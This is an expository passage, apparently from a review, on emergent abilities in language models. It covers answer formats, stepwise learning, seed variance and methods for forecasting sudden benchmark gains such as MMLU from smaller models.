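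A model could still benefit from loose associations, such as a word in the correct option that often occurs near a word in the question. A score of 32% may reflect little more than that. These associations are a less convincing explanation for Falcon-7B's 80.6% on ARC-Easy, although they probably help there too.

The cloze format is harder for strong models. Llama 3 70B gets 31% of ARC Challenge questions wrong in the cloze format and 6.3% wrong when it answers with a letter. Robinson and colleagues explain that cloze scores can be too low because the model can't compare the options and may give the correct answer a low probability if its wording is rare. For example, Shakespeare's unusual phrasing counts against the right answer when the model must pick the line from *Macbeth*. The format also doesn't work properly for options such as "none of the above".

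On MMLU, Llama 3 70B scores 79.8% with letters and 60.7% in the cloze format. Using only the cloze format would greatly underestimate this model, just as using only letters would underestimate Falcon-7B.

Mixing the formats can also distort comparisons. On ARC Challenge, the published cloze scores of Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B are nearly equal, at 59.4% and 60.2%, but their letter scores are 67.6% and 78.6%. Gu and colleagues recommend testing every model in both formats and using the better score. This avoids flat stretches at the bottom of the curve, but the curve can still bend where the letter score overtakes the cloze score.

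A more basic difficulty is that a model may not store a fact in one place that every format can draw on. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B throughout its training on 230 facts, such as the capitals of countries. They asked for each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and choosing from a list. They counted the model as competent in a format once it reliably recalled at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

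They then reasoned that if all formats draw on the same store, the model should be able to recall a fact in any format at which it is already competent, provided it can recall that fact in another. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the model did not. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%, so greater size did not remove the inconsistency. In other models, they found small sets of components whose removal impaired recall of a fact in one format but left it largely intact in the others.

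A cloze score therefore doesn't measure knowledge alone, and a model that scores well may need more than symbol binding to answer multiple-choice questions. But Elhelo and colleagues also found that facts learned in formats where the model produces the answer itself usually became available in other formats, while the reverse was less common. Answering correctly without lettered options is therefore a reasonable, though imperfect, sign that a model will be able to use the fact in other formats.

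### Why was there no flat stretch on RACE?

Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, which is also a multiple-choice exam, improved from the start while MMLU scores stayed flat. If answering with a letter were the obstacle on MMLU, it would probably hold down RACE scores too. This supports their suspicion that MMLU is simply harder.

However, RACE scores have not always risen smoothly with model size. Robinson and colleagues note that Gopher's developers used answer letters on this test. On its high-school version, the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher scored 30.6% and the 280-billion-parameter one scored 71.6%. The smaller model was not far above chance, even though it had a passage to consult.

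The two results might differ because of the training text or how the testers scored the answers. Du and colleagues describe their prompts for RACE and MMLU as similar. If their models also had to answer RACE questions with letters, they could already use letters to some extent while their MMLU scores were flat, and MMLU's difficulty would better explain the flat scores. Testing the same snapshots on both exams in both formats would settle the matter.

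Early in training, OLMo-7B-0424 scored above chance on MMLU in the cloze format but at chance when answering with letters. The questions were the same in both formats, so their difficulty can't be the whole explanation for the chance-level score.

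## Can smooth averages and abrupt learning both be true?

Loss on ordinary text falls smoothly as models grow, while scores on tests such as MMLU can stay at chance for a long time and then rise. Both could be true if a model learns a very large number of separate things, each fairly suddenly but at different model sizes or points in training. Averaging over all of them would then give a smooth curve.

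### Many small steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They suppose that predicting text takes many indivisible facts and skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first. The share of predictions that depend on the k-th most useful one follows a power law:

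p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α sets how quickly usefulness declines, and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. Suppose each prediction depends on one quantum, and learning that quantum cuts the loss on those predictions from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of about

L = a + (b − a) / (α × ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss minus its minimum value a follows a power law in model size.

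In this invented example, α is 1, each quantum takes up a million parameters, and learning a quantum cuts the loss from 4 to 1 wherever that quantum is relevant. The average losses come from adding up the exact shares.

| Parameters | Quanta learned | Average loss | Loss on predictions that need the tenth quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 2.18 | 4 |
| 2 million | 2 | 1.72 | 4 |
| 4 million | 4 | 1.40 | 4 |
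| 8 million | 8 | 1.21 | 4 |
| 16 million | 16 | 1.11 | 1 |

The tenth quantum matters for only 0.6% of predictions, so learning it lowers the average loss by about 0.02, too little to notice from the average alone. Real models improve much more slowly than this. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 6%.

The theory also suggests why scores on some benchmarks jump and others don't. A score rises gradually if the questions depend on quanta that models learn at widely different sizes, and suddenly if they depend on a single quantum or on several that models learn at about the same size. Models probably learn the facts needed for MMLU at widely different sizes, but all its questions use the same answer format, so learning that format could produce a jump.

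In this theory, the threshold for a skill also depends on the training text. Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill. If a skill helps with one prediction in ten million and takes 1,000 examples to learn, the model needs ten billion tokens. If the skill came up twice as often in the text, the model would need half as many tokens.

They tested the theory on an artificial task of 500 puzzles, some of which appear far more often than others. In each puzzle, the network must determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones add up to an odd number. Small networks typically went from failing a puzzle to solving it once the network or the training set passed a certain size, yet the average loss followed a smooth power law. The researchers built the task to match their assumptions, so the result shows that the mechanism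 can work but doesn't show that language has the same structure.

### Do language models learn in steps?

Michaud and colleagues then looked at about ten million tokens in ordinary text, using Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that tokens in this larger group depend on several quanta. They concede that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be chance, because they had only one training run per size.

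Stronger evidence comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, who carried out more than 110 training runs with models of up to about six billion parameters. They followed the loss on individual tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to each:

loss ≈ final level + drop × [1 − σ(λ × (t − τ))]

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, τ is the time when the model learns the token, and λ sets how suddenly the loss drops. The loss typically stayed flat, fell within a short interval and then levelled off again.

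Wang and colleagues then checked whether the timing of these drops explains the overall curve. They gave every token a drop of the same average shape and kept only the differences in timing. This was enough to reproduce how fast the overall loss fell as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. It also worked across models trained on different amounts of text and models of different sizes. The total was smooth because models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later.

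Giving more weight during training to texts with many tokens that the model was about to learn made the loss on separate text fall 11% faster.

An S-shaped curve has only one drop, so fitting it picks out the largest change and misses smaller ones. This may be why Wang and colleagues emphasize single transitions where Michaud and colleagues saw several. The results also concern single tokens in ordinary text, but a correct exam answer may depend on many things the model learned at different times.

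*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the quantization model for treating skills as independent, when some may build on others. Michaud and colleagues had raised the same concern. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) still uses the model to argue that a network design that can express more kinds of computation should predict text better at the same size, because it can learn more of the separate tasks.

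### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also conceal large changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 open models on six multiple-choice tasks with reported jumps. These were MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks, on arithmetic, Persian questions, Hindu mythology, combinations of concepts, and analogies. Their score for each question was

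−(1 − correct option's share of the probability)²

where the share counts only the listed options. The score is 0 for a model that is certain of the right answer and −0.56 for one that gives each of four options 25%.

They grouped the questions by how well models below the threshold did on them and plotted each group separately. On the easiest questions, scores rose with training compute, then fell, then rose again. On the hardest, scores fell and then rose. These two trends roughly offset each other in the range where the overall score was flat. The overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easiest questions began their second rise.

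Two of Wu and Lo's example MMLU questions show how this works. The table lists the probability that each of three Pythia models assigned to the correct option.

| Question | 70M | 160M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which structure is part of the small intestine? (easy) | 32% | 43% | 27% |
| Which features do all fresh impact craters share? (hard) | 17% | 2% | 14% |
| Average | 24.5% | 22.5% | 20.5% |

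The average stays within a few points of chance, but probabilities on individual questions change by up to 16 points from one model to the next.

Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain something that misleads models once they have learned a little. One question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option the lowest average probability, 18%, and gave 29% to the option that would be right without the negation. For the easy questions, they point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's results on new data improve, worsen and then improve again as it grows.

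Part of the pattern may arise simply because Wu and Lo ranked the questions using the same small models whose trends they plotted. If those models were mostly guessing, a question would count as easy when the option they gave the highest probability happened to be right. As the guesses became more confident, scores would rise on these questions and fall on the others, and both trends would reverse as the probabilities moved back toward 25% per option. The crater question fits this account, since the 160-million-parameter model gave one wrong option a probability of 82% and the one-billion-parameter model gave it only 36%. The early trends could then cancel out without any change in the models' knowledge, although the later improvement on both groups would still be real.

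Wu and Lo found that the grouping doesn't produce these trends on ARC, HellaSwag or a third task, all of which improve steadily with scale. When they measured accuracy instead of the continuous score, results on the easy questions still rose, fell and rose again, but results on the hardest ones stayed near zero without a clear recovery.

### Forecasting the rise from the two trends

Wu and Lo used the two trends to forecast accuracy above the threshold, in a procedure they call Slice-and-Sandwich:

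1. Take only the models below the threshold and divide the questions into easy, medium and hard.
2. Fit one curve to the scores on the easy questions and another to the scores on the hard ones.
3. Extend both curves to larger amounts of compute and average them.
4. Convert the result to accuracy, using the nearly straight-line relation between score and accuracy in the small models.

The thresholds were about 3.2·10²² FLOP for MMLU, 6.3·10²² for arithmetic and 2.0·10²³ for the Persian questions. The MMLU threshold is about three times the 10²² FLOP that Wei and Tay gave.

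Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise on MMLU, but the usual method of fitting a single S-shaped curve to accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the usual method gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration. On the analogies task, where accuracy had been slipping slightly, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted a rise but somewhat overestimated it, while the S-shaped curve stayed flat.

These results are weaker than they look, because Wu and Lo set each threshold by hand after seeing where accuracy rose. A forecaster working before the larger models existed would not have known where to put it. Wu and Lo also fitted the hard questions with a quadratic, which must keep rising once it has turned upward, so the predicted recovery comes partly from the choice of curve.

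More flexible curves gave poor forecasts. With the original settings, the MMLU forecast failed when the data stopped at 2·10²² FLOP instead of 3.2·10²².

### Same size, different outcome

All of these comparisons treat a model of a given size as having one level of ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers on addition at each size, each with a different random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards and with hints marking the position of each digit. The test was whether they could add 40-digit numbers.

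At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the average over all runs and the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right rose more smoothly, except for a sharp change between two and three layers.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any single token of each answer, which changes continuously. The runs still formed two groups, so exact-match scoring did not create the split.

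Success can first become possible at a smaller model size than the one at which it becomes the usual outcome. For addition, some runs began to do well with three layers, or with two attention heads in each layer, but the most common result jumped only in larger models. Anyone who trained one model per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

A changing success rate can even make larger models look worse. In a task that required counting up from one number to another, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. The successful runs kept getting better with width, so the dip came from fewer runs succeeding.

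Larger models aren't always more uniform, either. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. English speakers turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb. Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that tell the two rules apart. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

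### Does MMLU performance depend on luck too?

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took two finished base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and replaced the parameters of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. Then they trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. They report 80 resets for each mixture.

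| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Results for Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All runs around 25% or above |

With the 10% mixture, all runs of the larger model scored around 25% or above. Its runs also split into groups, but only when the mixture contained a smaller share of MMLU questions. The smaller model's runs with the 10% mixture remained split when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the answers, and in a statistical test, a single cluster was very unlikely to produce such results (p < 0.001). Loss on the training text showed no split.

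This jump differs from the one in the original MMLU results because the runs near 0% failed to produce a valid answer letter. Hendrycks and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the four letters, so a model with the same problem would have scored about 25%. The experiment shows that chance can determine whether a small model relearns the answer format. It doesn't show that chance determines whether the model rises from 25% to 44%.

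The resets are also a limited substitute for new training runs. Most of each model kept what it had learned in its original training, so the runs could differ only in how they retrained the last part. The larger model went through its new training data five times, compared with twice for the smaller one, so its more consistent results may partly reflect the extra training.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten complete training runs at each of five model sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. Accuracy on several benchmarks was generally consistent among models of the same size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and their loss spiked suddenly. But models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, so models with similar accuracy made different mistakes. Every model performed at chance on the hardest tasks,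 so these runs can't show what happens around a threshold.

Madaan and colleagues trained ten models closer to the size in question, with seven billion parameters each. All ten scored near chance on MMLU, with no sign of a second, more successful group. Ten failures out of ten are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 26%, the 95% upper bound. Training each model took about 9·10²¹ FLOP, just below the supposed threshold, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment just above it.

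### Abrupt changes within one training run

Within a single training run, too, the overall loss can fall steadily while the model suddenly acquires a particular skill. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known case, induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B".

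In the models where researchers first studied them, induction heads formed within a short stretch of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump, but the difference between the loss on the 500th token of a text and the loss on the 50th changed abruptly, because the models had become much better at using the earlier text.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for such changes without deciding in advance which skill to look for. Their method splits each training step's change to the model's parameters into movements along separate directions and estimates how much each movement raised or lowered the loss on each token. It then groups tokens whose losses changed at the same time along the same direction.

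They tried it on a nine-million-parameter model learning three-digit addition. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that require a carry, which never made up more than 51% of any group. With the new method, carries made up 97% of one group. About 36% of the new method's groups also improved suddenly after the overall loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

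The new method produces separate groups for each direction, so it has more chances to find one that is nearly pure. Still, carrying is a plausible example of a skill that average loss hides, since it matters for only some digits of some sums and builds on single-digit addition. The method also found groups of grammatical patterns in a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues have tried it only on small models because it takes a lot of computation.

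*In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports that sharp drops in loss coincided with models learning to copy facts from earlier in the input. Two later skills, recognizing identity elements and ruling out impossible answers, appeared together without a sharp transition, apparently because they built on copying. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many parts of a network changed gradually but their combined effect was abrupt. A sudden improvement in a score therefore doesn't prove that anything inside the model changed suddenly.

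The timing of an abrupt change can be either regular or random. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a formula for the number of training steps before induction heads appear:

steps = e^13.54 × B^−0.47 × C^−0.589

Doubling the number of text sequences in each training step makes the change happen after about 28% fewer steps, and doubling their length in tokens makes it happen after about 34% fewer. By contrast, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that Pythia models of the same size acquire some abilities at different, random points in training, when they learn where in the text to look for the relevant information.

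### What one model per size can show

The original thresholds came from one model at each size, so randomness between runs could have shifted them. Suppose successful runs solve 80% of a test, failed runs solve none of it, and the share of runs that succeed rises steadily with size. The last column gives the chance that a researcher who trains one model per size sees the first success at that size.

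| Parameters | Runs that succeed | Average accuracy over many runs | Chance of the first success here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| 2 billion | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| 4 billion | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| 8 billion | 60% | 48% | 21% |
| 16 billion | 80% | 64% | 11% |

Although average accuracy rises gradually throughout, the researcher would most likely report a jump from 0% to 80%, and could place it almost anywhere in a sixteenfold range of model sizes. In the remaining 3% of cases, none of the five models would succeed.

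GPT-3's arithmetic improved sharply on several tasks between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. The results on those tasks all come from the same two models, so they don't independently confirm that 13 billion is special. With a different random seed, the jump might have appeared at a neighbouring size.

Luck is much less likely to explain the overall difference between small and large models on MMLU, because that difference appeared in all three of the original families.

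One successful model proves that its size is sufficient, at least with its training data, but when a model fails, another of the same size might still succeed. The ten-billion-parameter figure is based on the failures of smaller models, each trained only once. Even ten runs per size would give only a rough success rate, with a standard error of 16 percentage points if half of them succeeded. For the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, ten runs would have used almost three-quarters as much compute as training the 175-billion-parameter model once.

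## Can the rise be predicted from smaller models?

If emergent abilities are unpredictable, forecasts based on smaller models should fail. Researchers have made many such forecasts since 2022. The success of these forecasts has depended largely on whether the smaller models already scored above chance.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

Accuracy is hard to extrapolate directly, so many forecasters first predict loss, which falls more smoothly, and then estimate accuracy from it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's developers did this for the ARC Challenge benchmark. They first related training compute to the probability that their small models assigned to the correct answers, then related that probability to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. They fitted the curve to both the small models and older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute.

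Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the two-step method on eight multiple-choice benchmarks in the cloze format. They trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. Training the 16 small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones.

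The first step predicts the loss on the correct answers from parameters N and training tokens D, and the second turns that loss into accuracy. For MMLU, the fitted formulas are

L = 38.07 / N^0.23 + 100.09 / D^0.24 + 0.45

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + exp(−4.83 × (L − 0.62)))

When the loss is high, the second formula gives 26%, which is close to guessing. Here are its results for three models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss on correct answers | Accuracy |
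|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 190 million | 3.8 billion | 1.43 | 27.5% |
| Largest small model | 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 0.94 | 39.0% |
| Target | 6.9 billion | 3.95 trillion | 0.75 | 51.5% |

The last two scores are somewhat too high because the published constants are rounded. With the unrounded constants, the forecast came within 0.6 points of the seven-billion-parameter target's actual score of about 49%, and the forecast for the 13-billion-parameter model was off by 0.3 points. The seven-billion-parameter target used about 80 times as much compute as the largest of the small models.

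Other benchmarks were harder to predict. The forecasts for ARC Challenge missed by 10 and 11 points, and the average error over all eight benchmarks was about four points. Bhagia and colleagues found larger errors on benchmarks where the loss fluctuated more between neighbouring snapshots of a model. They also tried a loss that accounts for the wrong answer options, which help determine accuracy. This made the MMLU forecasts much worse, with errors of 9 and 10 points, partly because small errors in the predicted loss led to large errors in the predicted accuracy.

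For some benchmarks, another measure may predict accuracy better than loss does. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B during its training. On ARC Challenge, a substitute measure gave an error of about 2 points, while two curves based on loss gave errors of 7 (S-shaped) and 13 (exponential). On ARC-Easy, however, the substitute did worst of the three.

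### When every small model is guessing

The MMLU forecast worked because the small models could score above chance in the cloze format. If they had all been guessing, their scores would have fit almost any curve. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test follows

accuracy = 25% + 75% / (1 + exp(−3 × (x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and m is the midpoint of the rise. Three invented curves differ only in their midpoints.

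| Training FLOP | Midpoint at 10^22.5 | Midpoint at 10²⁴ | Midpoint at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10²⁰ | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10²¹ | 25.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10²³ | 86.3% | 28.6% | 25.0% |

Scores from the three small models can't distinguish these curves, because a difference of 0.8 points is within the usual variation between training runs. Yet the curves' forecasts for 10²³ FLOP range from 25% to 86%.

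*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100%, but it scored 12%.

Bhagia and colleagues met the same problem when they switched MMLU to the letter format. They could not extrapolate from their small models, so they used snapshots taken while the two target models were training. Letter scores began at chance, rose rapidly and then improved slowly. For each target model, the rapid rise came at the same point on every benchmark, after about 70,000 training steps for the smaller model and 20,000 for the larger. The benchmarks cover different subjects, so the models were probably learning the answer format.

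Those two points correspond to 1.2·10²² and 1.3·10²² FLOP, so in this family the rise came at nearly the same compute in both sizes. The largest of the small models had used only 2·10²¹ FLOP. Forecasting became easy again once the rise was over. Snapshots from the first half of one run and the first quarter of the other predicted the final MMLU letter scores to within 0.4 points.

### Measuring success rates close to zero

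Some scores look flat only because the test is too coarse to detect small improvements. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which lets a model attempt each problem repeatedly until it succeeds. If r successes take K attempts, the estimated success rate is r / K. With up to about 100,000 attempts per problem, the method could measure success rates of around one in 100,000.

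They expected the success rate to follow

success rate = exp(−c / N^α)

so that the logarithm of −ln(success rate) is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and α is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in parameters then halves −ln(success rate), and the success rate goes from 0.001% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 24% and 49%. A test of 100 problems with one attempt each would probably show zero for the first two models, although the second is about 300 times as likely to succeed.

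Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of one with 2.4 billion. They predicted it best when they fitted most problems separately, using the loss on the correct answer to help.

| Test | Predicted | Actual | Error relative to the actual rate |
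|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs), first series | 5.99% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emojis), second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error the paper highlights is the smallest of the four. The target model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model used for the forecast, and it still failed at least 94% of the time. So the experiment shows that progress can be regular while ordinary scores are near zero, but it doesn't test whether the steep part of the curve can be forecast.

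PassUntil can't help with MMLU either, because it requires a task on which guessing almost never succeeds.

On some tasks, success rates rose faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model has to follow an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, improvement accelerated as the models grew, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues proved that if a task needs several correct steps in a row and each step follows the formula, improvement on the whole task should slow as models grow, because the hardest step limits it. They therefore suggest a different explanation for the acceleration, that a model has several ways to solve a task and a better one takes over at larger sizes. They tested this idea only by showing that it fits the curves better, and each task had just 20 questions.

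### Bringing the threshold forward by fine-tuning

To predict the rise on a multiple-choice test, researchers need another source of information from models below the threshold. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pre-training loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, they did so at a still higher loss.

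Snell and colleagues described accuracy with a line that is flat until the loss falls below a threshold E and then rises:

accuracy = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

They let the threshold depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

E = k × (ln n)^α + C

The other letters are constants fitted to the results of many fine-tuning runs. Setting n to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives a forecast of the threshold for a model that has not been fine-tuned.

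The method was tested on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. The forecasts used only snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance on all four tests. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models rose above chance during training, which showed where the true thresholds were. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true threshold, measured in loss.

Snell and colleagues removed the most capable snapshots one by one to see how early they could have made the forecast. The table compares the training compute of the first model above the threshold with that of the best model needed for a successful forecast.

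| Test | How far ahead, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the actual loss. That limit is fairly generous, since the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a difference of only about 0.1 between models with 3 and 13 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Many of the forecasts were considerably closer, though.

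Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check, about a difficult programming test called APPS. The three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems. The researchers predicted that models trained on the same data would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

It's still unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might bring out an ability the small model already has, or it might speed up learning that more pre-training would have produced anyway. The forecast can work in either case.

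### Giving small models part of the solution

van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier instead of changing the model. They have three ways to do this. The first shows the model the beginning of a worked solution, and the second shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden. In the third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token the smaller model writes.

Accuracy rises smoothly as the model gets more help, even if it scores almost zero without any. Help also acts much like extra training compute, so a single S-shaped curve can describe both:

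accuracy ≈ floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(β₁ × log₁₀ compute + β₂ × help + β₃)

Here σ rises from 0 to 1, and the β terms are fitted constants. The forecaster fits the curve to small models' results at many levels of help, then sets help to zero to predict a larger model's performance on the original test.

The main trial used Delphi, a family of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. On GSM8K without help, every model trained with less than 10²² FLOP solved between 0.5% and 2% of the problems. The largest, trained with 10²³ FLOP, solved 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted this score to within 3 points using the third kind of help and only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP. An ordinary S-shaped curve missed it by 13 points. Across all families and tests, including AIME and a set of very difficult expert questions, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to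 4.3.

This is the best evidence so far that a rise can be predicted from models well below it, since the target model used 1,000 times as much compute. But like Slice-and-Sandwich, the method has been tried only on large models that already existed. It also needs a correct worked solution to each problem. Delphi was the only model family in the study designed to measure the effects of scale.

Variation between training runs also affected the forecasts. The average forecast error on Delphi was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several runs at most of the smaller sizes, and 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each size. A developer who trains only one model at each small size may therefore get a poor forecast even with a good method.

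### How common are clean trends?

The successful forecasts might come from tests on which performance is unusually easy to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked this in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 tasks (39%) showed a nearly straight-line trend in performance after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

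The other 61% may still be predictable by other methods. An abrupt rise can follow an S-shaped curve, for example, which is predictable once enough of the curve is visible. But a forecaster can't assume a straight line.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that some trends changed when they altered details that seem unimportant. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by plotting scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, against loss. The RedPajama models appeared to reach good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models appeared to do so when it was measured on computer code, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

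CommonsenseQA showed a clean trend in one set of experiments and an irregular one in another. The two sets differed in the number of answer options, among other things. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the trend disappeared in one set because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that forecasts are often reliable in controlled experiments but much less so across models that different developers trained in different ways.

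Poor tuning may hide some trends in small models. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues show that loss follows a predictable law in models with as few as four million parameters if researchers thoroughly tune settings such as the learning rate. They could see no law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but with 256 they could accurately predict the loss of larger models.

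Small errors in the curve grew as it extended to larger models. Estimates from different samples of training runs agreed near the tested sizes but diverged at much larger ones, mainly because the lowest achievable loss is hard to estimate from small models. The paper recommends using small models to compare designs trained on the same data, but it doesn't offer a way to predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

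### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Lourie, Hu and Cho also worked on *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that doesn't assume a particular curve. The team trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on the histories of 144 training runs. Its input is a language model's past accuracy on a task and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens of ordinary text. From the first 20% of a run, NeuNeu predicts accuracy over the remaining 80%.

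Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's predictions were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves based on loss, even though those curves used the true future loss. It also did well on 13 tasks left out of its training, and in 76.6% of cases it correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score. It gives a range with each prediction, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

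An error of two points is less impressive on tasks where scores hardly change. On MMLU, NeuNeu's average error was 2.0 points, but always predicting the average score from its training data would have given an error of only 3.9. Most of the language models in the study had a billion parameters or fewer, and Hu and colleagues don't report separately how well NeuNeu predicts a jump from chance level. NeuNeu also needs the first fifth of the large model's own run, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to start that run.

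### What can a forecast warn about?

An average over many tasks is the easiest thing to predict, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel. If forecasts for 17 tasks are each off by about 10 points and the errors are independent, their average will typically be off by about 2.4 points. But the errors are not always independent. When the OLMo 2 models learned to use answer letters, their scores rose on every benchmark at once, and a forecast of the average would have missed that rise too.

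An average score is useful for planning and budgeting but is a poor warning of danger. If a model's score on one dangerous task out of 17 rises from 0% to 80%, the average rises by less than five points.

A forecast for a known task can give a more specific warning. Snell and colleagues mention deception, help with biological weapons and malicious software as abilities that policymakers would need time to prepare for. Their method could have predicted the rise on MMLU from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for it. But a developer who uses ten times as much compute for each new model could go from a model too small for the forecast to one that already has the ability. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes decisions may require forecasts much further ahead. OpenAI made such forecasts for GPT-4 on some tests where smaller models already scored above chance.

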